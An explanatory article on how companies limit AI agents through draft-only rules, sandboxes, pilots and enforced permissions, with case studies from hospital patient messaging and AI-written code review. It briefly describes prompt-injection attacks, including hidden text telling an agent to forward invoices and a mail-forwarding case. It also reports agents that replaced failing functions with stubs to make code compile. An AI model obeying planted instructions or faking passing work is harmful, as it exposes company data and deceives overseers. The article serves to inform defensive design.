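# Sandboxes, pilots and draft-only limits on AI agents in companies

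## What companies restrict and how

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal using software tools, such as email, a database or a command line. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork, and they often restrict them. An agent may write a message that only an employee can send, or recommend a payment that only a manager can approve. It may work on a copy of a company's systems, or serve a few customers for a few weeks before the company decides whether to extend the trial. These restrictions vary considerably in what they prevent. Two that look the same in a company's policy can also differ in strength, because software enforces one while the other is only a sentence in the agent's instructions.

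### From producing text to acting

The word "agent" has no agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Most systems called agents can plan and act over several steps with some independence. Their core is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so a second program gives it a goal and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request, such as to look up invoice 3071. The second program runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input, and this cycle repeats until the task ends. Because every action passes through this ordinary software before it reaches the company's systems, the company can place limits there that do not depend on how the model behaves.

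If a chatbot gets an invoice total wrong, the mistake has no effect until somebody relies on it, but an agent may post the wrong total to the ledger, and a later step may order stock or release a payment based on it. Agents are also hard to supervise because they can finish a harmful sequence of actions before anyone has checked the first one. Some mistakes are harder to undo than others. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong time, but nobody can reliably recall an email sent to someone outside the company, and a contract or sale creates obligations that remain after someone spots the error.

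### One invoice query, four arrangements

In an invented case, a manufacturer deducts $400 from a supplier's $4,200 invoice for late delivery. The supplier emails to say the goods arrived on time and asks for the $400 back. To settle this, someone has to find the invoice, compare the delivery record with the contract, write a reply and perhaps refund the money. An agent with access to the mailbox, the accounts and the payment system could do all of this unsupervised.

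Under a **draft-only limit**, the agent may prepare a message, document or code change, but a person must send, file or merge it. For example, the agent writes a reply and a clerk sends it. Bank of Singapore works this way on source-of-wealth memos, which set out where a private bank client's money came from. According to IMDA, agents extract the figures and write the draft, and staff validate and approve it. The limit gives the clerk a chance to catch a wrong or rude letter before it goes out, but the clerk can still send a wrong one.

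A draft-only limit also doesn't restrict what the agent reads. To write a reply to a supplier, the agent needs the accounts, which hold other suppliers' prices and bank details, and one of those prices may end up in the draft. Information can also leave the company without any email. If the agent can search the web, its query goes to an outside company. A tool from an outside vendor receives whatever the agent passes to it, and an agent with persistent memory may use what it read during one person's task in later work for someone else. Information can also reach the wrong people inside the company, as when an employee asks an innocent question and the agent's answer includes salary figures the employee has no right to see.

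Under a **suggest-only limit**, the agent may recommend a decision, but a person must make it. For example, the agent reports that the goods arrived on the 14th, that the contract allowed until the 15th, and that the company should refund the $400. The company pays only if the accounts manager approves. But the manager sees the agent's account of the case. If the agent mistook the dispatch date for the delivery date, its recommendation looks as sound as a correct one, and the manager will find the mistake only by opening the delivery record. The manager may never see a query that the agent wrongly files as resolved.

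A **sandbox** is an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, networks, credentials and systems an agent can reach. The manufacturer puts a copy of its accounts into one and lets the agent post the refund there. If the agent deletes half the ledger, staff discard the copy and start again. The live accounts are safe as long as the isolation holds. But the copy is as confidential as the original, and its data could leak through an open internet connection. Posting the refund in the sandbox also doesn't give the supplier an answer. Someone has to transfer the result to the real accounts, and a person who transfers 300 corrections at once also transfers the errors among them.

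A **pilot** is a trial with limited users, tasks or time that a company runs to decide whether and how to deploy an agent more widely. For example, an agent might handle queries from ten suppliers for a month, with permission to send replies and pay refunds itself. This limits how many suppliers a mistake can affect, but any wrong payment still sends out real money.

A short trial is also likely to miss rare errors. Suppose the ten suppliers send 40 queries in the month and the agent has an independent 1-in-500 chance of making a serious mistake on each. The chance of a month without a serious mistake is then 0.998 to the power of 40, or about 92%. If the company then extends the agent to 5,000 queries a year, it should expect about ten serious mistakes a year. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in guidance written with international partners, advises organisations to deploy agents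 incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. This is sensible, but a clean record on low-risk tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will handle the riskier ones that a company may want to add next.

A company can also require a person's approval during a task instead of at the end. A **permission prompt** is a request for the user to approve or refuse one action before the agent carries it out. IMDA reports that CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reads files without asking by default but needs approval to edit them. That approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, is permanent for the project or the command. Permanent approval saves the user many interruptions, but it also covers later uses of the command that the user has not seen, so Tencent has CodeBuddy ask again when an approved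 command looks suspicious.

### Enforced and instructed limits

An **enforced limit** is imposed by software or access rights. If configured correctly, it holds whatever the model does. An **instructed limit** exists only in the text given to the model and holds only if the model follows it.

The manufacturer's draft-only limit could be set by the agent's tools or by its instructions. The agent may have a tool that saves drafts but none that sends them, or it may have full use of the mailbox and instructions that include the line "never send an email without approval". Both versions produce drafts on an ordinary day, and a manager could truthfully describe either as draft-only.

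An agent that has been told not to send email may still send it, because the model may misread the instruction or lose track of it during a long task. An attacker may also try to override the instruction through prompt injection, which means planting text in the material an agent reads so that the model treats it as a command. For example, a supplier's email could contain a line in white letters on a white background telling the agent to forward the last twenty invoices to an outside address. Both instructions reach the model as text, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the company's. An agent with no way to send email cannot email the invoices, whichever instruction it follows. IMDA therefore advises companies to block a tool through access controls rather than tell the agent not to use it.

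Enforced limits can fail because an administrator grants the wrong access right or because a rule covers less than intended. For example, a block on payments above $500 does not stop two payments of $400. Many company requirements, such as "disclose nothing commercially sensitive", are also hard to write as fixed rules. For such risks, IMDA accepts that a model-based safeguard, such as a second model that screens each draft, may work best. Software can guarantee that the screening takes place, but not that the second model judges correctly.

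Human approval has the same weakness. A payment system can block any refund that a manager hasn't approved, but it can't make the manager read the request before approving it. The company also has to decide what happens when the manager is away. IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action by default in that case.

### Tools, permissions and approval

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* offers a useful division of what a company can restrict. It is an entry in the list of security risks for language-model applications kept by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Excessive agency is the weakness that lets a system do damage when its model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever the cause. This definition places the fault in what the system allows the model to do, so a company can reduce it without improving the model.

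The entry rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Steve Wilson, who founded the list, linked the edition to the move from models that generate content to agents that act. In OWASP's announcement (2026), he urged companies to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be tricked, and to put enforceable controls around it.

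OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes:

- **Excessive functionality** concerns which tools the agent has. A developer wants an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. Or a team tries a tool during development, prefers another, and forgets to remove the first. Open-ended tools carry the most risk: a developer who gives an agent a command line so that it can save a file has given it every other command as well.
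- **Excessive permissions** concern what the tools can reach. A tool meant only for reading may log in to a database through an account that can also change and delete records, or may fetch one user's documents through an account that can open everybody's. The manufacturer's agent needs the records of one supplier, and the company can restrict its account to those.
- **Excessive autonomy** concerns what the agent may do without approval. OWASP's example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

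OWASP gives the example of an AI personal assistant that summarises incoming email. The developer chose an extension that can also send email, so an attacker can write a message that tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. OWASP describes three restrictions that could prevent this. The developer could switch to an extension that only reads mail, log in to the mail service with read-only rights, or require the user to review every draft and press "send".

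Either of the first two remedies is stronger than the third, because it removes the extension's ability to forward mail altogether. The third stops the attack only if the user notices an odd recipient before clicking send. But it is the only one of the three available to a company whose agent is meant to write to people, which partly explains why draft-only limits are attractive even though they depend on the user's attention. OWASP also suggests capping how many emails the extension can send in a given time, but only to reduce the damage.

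IMDA groups an agent's tools and permissions together as its "action-space" and treats autonomy separately. It defines autonomy more broadly than OWASP does, including how far the agent plans its own work. An agent that must follow a fixed procedure therefore has less autonomy than one that uses its own judgment, even if neither asks for approval. Human involvement ranges from approving every action, through approving significant steps or only critical ones, to just observing and perhaps auditing the record afterwards. Action-space and autonomy can vary independently. For example, a coding agent that can search any file as it sees fit but change none has a good deal of autonomy but little power. An agent that edits files and browses the web, with a person approving each step, has more power but less autonomy.

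A company can set different limits for different tasks. Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. According to IMDA, the agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

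### What review catches

Wherever a person checks an agent's work, the strength of the limit depends on the **catch rate**, the share of wrong or dangerous items that a reviewer stops or corrects. The number of errors that get through is

errors that get through = items × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the manufacturer's agent drafts 1,000 replies and 20 of them (2%) are wrong. A clerk who catches 60% of the wrong drafts stops 12, and the other 8 reach suppliers.

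The formula gives every error the same weight, so a misspelt name counts as much as a leaked bank account. It also leaves out the clerk's time, which the company has to set against the benefit of review. The clerk's catch rate can also fall, for at least two reasons.

**Approval fatigue** is the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests, most of them harmless. If 49 of every 50 drafts are fine, a clerk reviewing drafts learns that approving is nearly always right and gives the bad one the same glance as the rest. Extra approval steps can make this worse by adding more harmless requests.

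**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even without a long queue, a manager may accept the day's only recommendation because last month's were all correct. IMDA warns that people over-trust a system especially when it has been reliable in the past, so review can get worse as an agent improves. If the error rate in the example halves to 1% but the catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, 8 errors still get through.

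To detect both problems, IMDA suggests that companies track how often reviewers reject or change the agent's work and how long they spend reviewing it. A very low rate of changes may indicate rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that there were few errors to find. The clerk who stops 12 of the 20 wrong drafts among 1,000 changes 1.2% of all drafts, the same share as a clerk who catches every error when only 12 drafts are wrong. To tell these cases apart, the company has to find out how many drafts were wrong to begin with, for example by having a second person check a sample of approved drafts or by adding known errors to the queue.

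## Draft replies to patients in hospitals

The draft-only limit on AI-written replies to patients is one of the most closely studied. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 90% of American health systems have a patient portal, a website or app where patients read their records and write to their care team. Messages rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and have stayed high, so clinicians often answer them after hours. In 2023, Stanford and other hospitals began testing a tool that drafts replies, made by Epic, an American company that sells electronic health record software.

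### From the patient's message to the reply

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, describe the version that Stanford tested:

1. A patient's message arrives, and Stanford's system passes it to Epic's. It holds back messages that have an attachment, are not in English, or come from someone writing on the patient's behalf.
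2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that Epic selected to keep costs down, sorts the message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork.
3. Each category has its own prompt. The software adds the patient's message, some facts from the record (such as age, department and allergies) and the last clinic note.
4. GPT-4, a larger OpenAI model, writes a draft from this material.
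5. The clinician opens the message, sees the draft, and clicks either "start with draft" or "start blank reply".

The clinician can then rewrite the draft, delete it or send it unchanged. The patient receives nothing until the clinician sends a reply. This is an enforced limit, because the model does nothing after writing the draft. The tool also has very little autonomy by IMDA's measure, since it follows a fixed sequence and doesn't choose which tools to use.

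Epic now offers the drafting function as part of Art, its AI assistant for clinicians. According to Washington University in St. Louis's IT department, Art reads the message, looks at relevant parts of the record and drafts a reply. Clinicians in that health system receive more than 5 million messages a year, so even a small share of bad replies would affect many patients.

### Four faulty drafts

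Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, measured how many errors 20 primary care physicians caught in AI-written drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that each physician reviewed and edited 18 replies to common patient questions, then "sent" them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained known errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses when a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

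At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with the ketoacidosis reply. One physician corrected all four drafts, while the other 19 each sent at least one message with an error. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, a summary of the study for clinicians.

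Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited something else in the draft and left the error in. A hospital that took edits as proof of checking would have counted those replies as checked.

In a survey afterwards, 19 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 thought them safe to use. All but one of the physicians had sent at least one reply containing an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts safe.

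Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts made the physicians less vigilant, a kind of automation bias that grows as a system becomes more reliable. They also suggest that a plausible answer can stop a physician from considering other diagnoses, and that overwork reduces diligence. The second explanation fits the ketoacidosis case, where the reader had to think of something the draft left out, but not the misspelt medicine, which was on the screen and which at least 13 physicians also missed.

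Twenty physicians from one region are a small sample. If 13 of 20 miss an error, a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 43% to 82%. The exercise included only four errors, and physicians might do better or worse on the mistakes the tool makes in ordinary use. Every physician worked from drafts, so the exercise can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves. They also had no real patient to worry about, and a doctor who already knew the child was diabetic would probably have read the message differently.

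The exercise may also have made the physicians look better than they would at work, because more than one draft in five was faulty. If errors are rarer in a real inbox, physicians may pay less attention there. The simulation doesn't show how often physicians in hospitals generally catch errors, but even with a miss rate of 43%, a physician's approval would not prove that a reply is correct.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

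In real inboxes, clinicians ignore most drafts. Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. The clinicians sent 12,844 replies, and a draft was available for 9,621 of them. The average clinician started from the draft 20% of the time, counting each clinician equally regardless of how many messages they handled. Across all available drafts, about one in seven was used. Use ranged from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among pharmacists in the same clinics.

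The drafts saved no measurable time. Handling a reply took an average of 260 seconds before the trial and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the clinicians' average score for mental load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and they reported less exhaustion. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and the study had no comparison group, so something other than the drafts may explain part of the improvement.

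A New York City health system had similar results. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed its activity logs from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that 75 staff used 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. Turnaround was 6.76% faster with drafts, or about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the tool also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to read or skip.

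At UC San Diego Health the drafts seem to have added work. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, found that access to drafts was associated with longer reading time, longer replies and no change in reply time. Hu and colleagues report draft use rates of 12% and 17.5% in two other pilots. In the second, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found low use, almost universal editing and inconsistent time savings in the live trials among its 35 studies of AI drafts.

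Most of those live trials used GPT-4, so they may understate how useful a newer model would be. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tested more recent models at Dartmouth. They collected 146,000 exchanges from a hospital portal between January 2020 and September 2024, each pairing a patient's message with a clinician's reply. They used 144,000 to train models and drew their test cases from the rest. They had models draft replies and measured how closely each draft matched a clinician's reply to the same message.

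The measure combines precision (P), the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall (R), the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The overall score is 2PR/(P + R), which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as the expected reduction in editing. The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average score of 0.26. Its average precision was 0.20, so the clinician would have had to delete four fifths of what it wrote, and its average recall was 0.43, so it supplied less than half of what the clinician wanted to say.

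Even that result may be optimistic. It comes from 100 partly synthetic messages, because the team kept real patient messages away from commercial models. On 300 real messages, three smaller models running on a secure server averaged 0.14 at best.

A low score doesn't make a draft wrong, though, because much of the expected editing reflects personal preference. When the team treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24. The lack of questions about symptoms looks more serious. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies, whereas models without special adaptation did so in 2% of drafts. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of replies by clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and complained of constant nausea.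 The draft suggested that the medicine might require a change in diet, and a physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

Dartmouth's announcement describes a portal that already uses AI to draft replies, but Seegmiller and colleagues write that their hospital network does not let them use their models on live messages. The 26% figure is therefore a prediction from past conversations, and nobody has yet tested it on clinicians at work.

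Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, uses a related feature. When a clinician reviews a laboratory or imaging result, Art drafts a comment explaining it to the patient. Memorial Hermann (2026) says that clinicians who start from the draft save an average of nine seconds per comment, and that Art has helped write more than 55,000 messages since a pilot in December 2025. At nine seconds each, that is about 138 hours saved across the whole health system.

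The hospital also reports 32% fewer follow-up messages from patients when clinicians started from Art's draft. If the draft caused that drop, it matters more than the nine seconds, since replying to a message took over four minutes at Stanford. But clinicians choose when to use a draft, and they may choose it mostly for simple results that raise few questions anyway.

### Why low use and weak checking go together

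Clinicians pass over four drafts in five, yet they missed two thirds of the errors in the simulation. This is probably in large part because deciding whether to use a draft and checking whether it is correct are separate tasks. A clinician can see at a glance that a draft is too long or has the wrong tone, but a polite, fluent reply about a child's stomach bug passes that first look even if it is wrong. Clinicians may therefore reject many clumsy drafts without removing the dangerous ones. Physicians in the simulation had also been told to review and edit every draft, while clinicians at work can write a reply from scratch.

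Proper checking also uses up the time that a draft is supposed to save. To notice the ketoacidosis, a physician has to read the parent's message closely, perhaps open the record, and consider what the draft doesn't mention, which is most of the work of writing a reply. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. A hospital that wants large time savings therefore has a reason to want physicians to edit little, but it is hard to tell whether a physician who edits little has checked the draft carefully.

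The formula from the previous section shows how use and checking together determine how many dangerous drafts reach patients. Suppose that 1,000 messages have drafts, and 7% of the drafts, or 70, could cause severe harm. The 7% comes from a simulation in cancer care that Hu and colleagues reviewed, and the rate may be quite different elsewhere. If clinicians start from 20% of the drafts, and dangerous drafts are as likely to be chosen as any others, they ignore 56 of the dangerous drafts and start from 14. If they catch a third of those 14, they stop only about 5, and about 9 reach patients.

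On these numbers, low use of the drafts protects patients far more than checking does. If use rose to 80% and nothing else changed, about 37 dangerous replies would reach patients. The error rate would have to fall by three quarters to keep the number at 9. Use can rise quickly. In the pilot where it began at 17.5%, it reached 35.8% in a follow-up that included nurses.

### Chatbots that answer patients directly

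Hospitals still say that clinicians review drafted replies. Memorial Hermann says that clinicians review, edit and personalise Art's drafts. Burdick said in Dartmouth's announcement that he does not foresee a portal sending patients replies that no clinician has edited. But patients in some health systems can now ask a chatbot a medical question in the same portal and get an answer that no clinician has seen.

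Epic launched Emmie, an assistant to help patients find their way around its MyChart portal, in August 2025. In March 2026 it presented Ask Emmie, which answers health questions using the patient's record. Trevor Berceau, a research and development director at Epic, said in TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026) that patients wanted to ask about symptoms and that Epic's staff had seen the potential of ChatGPT and similar products.

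According to HIT Consultant, Sutter Health was the first health system to go live with Ask Emmie. Sutter Health's *Emmie*, a page of questions and answers for patients, lists what the main assistant can and can't do. The assistant can answer general health questions and find or summarise notes, results, visits and messages in the patient's chart. It can't diagnose, give personalised medical advice, book appointments or write to the care team. It can access only what the patient can see, and it can't change the record.

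These restrictions probably differ in strength. Access rights can stop a chatbot from opening hidden notes or changing a record, but whether an answer is general education or personal advice depends on what the model writes. If a patient asks whether last week's blood test explains her tiredness, a useful answer drawn from her chart is close to personal advice. Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026) promises patients "immediate, personalized responses" based on their charts.

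What the assistant can do also seems to vary between hospitals. In TechTarget's example, a father asks about his son's pink eye, and Ask Emmie can put the father in the queue for a video visit. Sutter's version can only suggest that he make an appointment.

Care teams can't see the conversations. Berceau said that a doctor who could read them might give better care, but that some patients prefer to ask a chatbot about embarrassing symptoms. Sutter likewise tells patients that their providers won't see the chats, which are not part of the legal medical record. Patients can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Sutter advises them to talk to their provider before making decisions that could affect their health. This leaves patients to review the answers themselves. Most of the physicians in the simulation missed ketoacidosis, and a parent who asks about a vomiting child is even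 less likely to recognise it.

Hartford HealthCare, in Connecticut, went further when it launched the chatbot PatientGPT with the clinical AI company K Health in March 2026. TechTarget's *As AI chatbot trend grows, health systems choose to shape it* (2026) reports that PatientGPT answers patients' medical questions without prior review. If a patient asks about the side effects of a new medicine, it can assess whether they are normal and book an appointment. Its answers do not go out under a doctor's name.

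Vanderbilt University Medical Center chose a more cautious design, applying the draft-only limit to the patient's side of the conversation. Its assistant, which Vanderbilt Health began introducing in April 2026, asks patients a few questions about their concern and drafts their message to the care team. It gives no medical advice, and patients can decline the draft. It also collects some of the details that models drafting for clinicians rarely asked for in the Dartmouth test.

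Ask Emmie's effect on patients' protection depends on what they would have done without it. Patients who would have written to a doctor lose a clinician's review, however imperfect, while those who would have asked ChatGPT may be better off with a chatbot that has their chart and can suggest an appointment. Reid Health, a rural system in Indiana and Ohio, adopted Ask Emmie because it wanted patients to get answers from their own hospital instead of an outside chatbot.

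### Billing without approval

Epic plans to remove the draft-only limit from some billing work. Its billing assistant, Penny, helps staff write letters that appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay, and customers now produce these letters 23% faster. Epic (2026) says over time Penny "will complete coding sessions and appeal submissions independently" within guardrails that each organisation sets. Coding means assigning billing codes for a patient's care. According to Becker's Hospital Review, autonomous coding will start with emergency department and radiology visits.

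Epic also reports that staff at Summit Health, in New Jersey, accept 92% of Penny's answers on medication prior authorisation requests without edits. These are requests for an insurer's approval before a patient gets a medicine. The share is far higher than the 2.6% of patient replies that needed little or no editing. Forms have narrower answers than letters, so Penny's drafts may be better. Staff may also be accepting answers without checking them properly, so the 92% alone isn't evidence that Penny needs no reviewer.

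An insurer can still reject an appeal that Penny submits alone, but a patient who acts on a chatbot's answer has no such second check. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) reported from Epic's customer meeting in August that the company believes people must stay involved in care planning. Two months later, Diaz's *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (2026) reported that the company was exploring agents for routine visits to reduce appointment delays.

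## Code that agents write and people merge

Programmers used a draft-only limit on each other long before they had agents. On most software teams, a developer works on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main code. Colleagues read the changed lines and either approve them or ask for corrections. Somebody then merges the branch, and the change goes into the product. The same procedure keeps an agent's code out of the product until a person merges it.

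Code reviewers have more help than a doctor who checks a drafted reply. They can run automated tests on a change before reading it and can usually undo a bad merge, though not the harm it has already done. But agents write code much faster than people can read it.

### What GitHub's agent may not do

GitHub is a Microsoft-owned platform where developers store code and review changes. Its Copilot coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, takes a task such as a bug report, works on it alone and opens a pull request with the result. GitHub lists several restrictions on it:

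- The agent can push code to only one branch, and it can't run Git commands (the usual way to change a project's history) directly.
- It can't mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it.
- The person who asked for the change can't approve it either. Otherwise, a developer could have the agent write some code, approve it alone, and so get around a rule that two people must see every change.
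- By default, automated workflows don't run on the agent's code until someone with write access to the project clicks a button.

These limits are enforced, so the agent can't merge harmful code even if a planted instruction leads it to write some. The rule about a second person is weaker than it looks, though. GitHub says the requester's approval doesn't count toward the number a project requires, so if a project requires none, the developer who gave the agent its task can presumably merge the result without asking anyone.

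In March 2026, GitHub let project administrators turn off the approval step for workflows triggered by its Copilot coding agent. Workflows are jobs that build and test code, and some have access to passwords and keys. Starting one automatically may expose those secrets to code that nobody has read, but waiting for someone to approve it delays the test results. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges both points.

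A second change, announced in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), lets administrators count Copilot's approval as one of the required ones. Copilot could already review pull requests and comment on them, and the new option has been available since September. It is off by default and still in public preview. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and pushing new code cancels Copilot's approval.

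GitHub's announcement does not specify whether Copilot may approve a pull request that its own agent wrote. If it may, a project that requires one approval could accept a change that no person has read. A person would still have to click "merge", so the company could truthfully describe its agent as draft-only.

### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to review when output rises quickly. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools and gave the researchers records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

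The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that using AI raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

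The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61. The company coped mostly by giving review to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
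| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. On that scale, the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, but much more slowly than the total.

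When a pull request gets no human review, the developer who directed the AI tool may still have read the code before proposing it, but no second person has checked it.

An approval without comment, like a draft sent without edits, doesn't by itself show whether anyone checked the work. But the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. If the additional code was as good as before and reviewers read it as carefully, they should have commented on more pull requests. Approval fatigue would explain why they didn't, but so would AI reviewers having already pointed out the obvious problems.

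AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge or rejection than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They didn't need more rounds of revision.

Across the company, delays in merging pull requests grew during 2025 and then shrank. At the peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from start to finish. For those with a written human comment, this threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The company-wide delay fell because fewer pull requests went through such careful review, and late in the study the company began to approve some automatically.

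Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most pull requests that people wrote with AI without explicit review. Contributors with little previous ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The reverse was true for pull requests written without AI. A newcomer's AI-assisted code presumably needs more checking, since the newcomer is less likely to notice when the AI has misunderstood the project.

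### Whether less review did damage

The company's data showed none of the usual warning signs. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. After merging an AI-labelled pull request, authors were somewhat more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within a week, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost as much. They seem to have been doing more work overall, not just more repairs.

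This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the lost review was unnecessary. A merge rate is a poor measure of quality once the people or programs deciding what to merge have changed. Reverts count only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. Nobody measured what share of mistakes the human or AI reviewers caught, and the study had no data on outages or on flaws that take a year to cause trouble. He and colleagues express much the same reservations.

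The people who wanted more output had little reason to look for such flaws, because the company measured output by counting merged pull requests. A careful reviewer who holds up a bad change lowers that count, at least for a while.

### More code, fewer additional releases

Review is one of several steps between writing code and giving users a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared three generations of tools. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised commits (the saved sets of changes that make up a branch) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

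The gains shrank at every later step. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. New apps became more common in four app stores, but downloads did not rise to match. The researchers attribute the gap to steps that people still do at human speed, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. They didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves.

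Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and 0 would mean not at all. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose that a finished product needs coding (C) and human work such as review and testing (H), that both start at 1, and that they matter equally. The standard formula for this elasticity is then

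output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human work stays at 1, output rises by about 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, so the closeness to the measured 30% means little. Once code is plentiful, a company gains almost nothing from a faster agent until people review and test more or the company stops requiring human review and testing.

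Review also can't be the only cause of the 30%. Someone has to decide what is worth building, and a team that merged all its code without reading it would still have to find users for what it built.

### A port that nobody could have read

Bun is a runtime, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought it in December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of crashes and memory leaks, many of which the programming language Rust prevents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release Claude model to translate the whole program from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

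The original had 535,496 lines, so the agents translated an average of about 48,700 a day. Sumner would have had to read 100 lines a minute without a break to get through that much in an eight-hour day. The pull request he merged added 1,009,272 lines, nearly twice as many as the original had. He read a lot of the code next to the original, but he could not have read most of it carefully. Most of the checking happened in four other ways.

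**The compiler**, which turns source code into a program that can run, rejects Rust code with certain memory errors. The first translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, and up to 64 agents at a time worked through them. Agents told to get everything to compile replaced some failing functions with stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do the work. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject long excuses for such workarounds, and the problem went away within hours.

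Each agent that wrote code had at least two AI reviewers, which examined every change before it entered the codebase. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice, which can crash a program.

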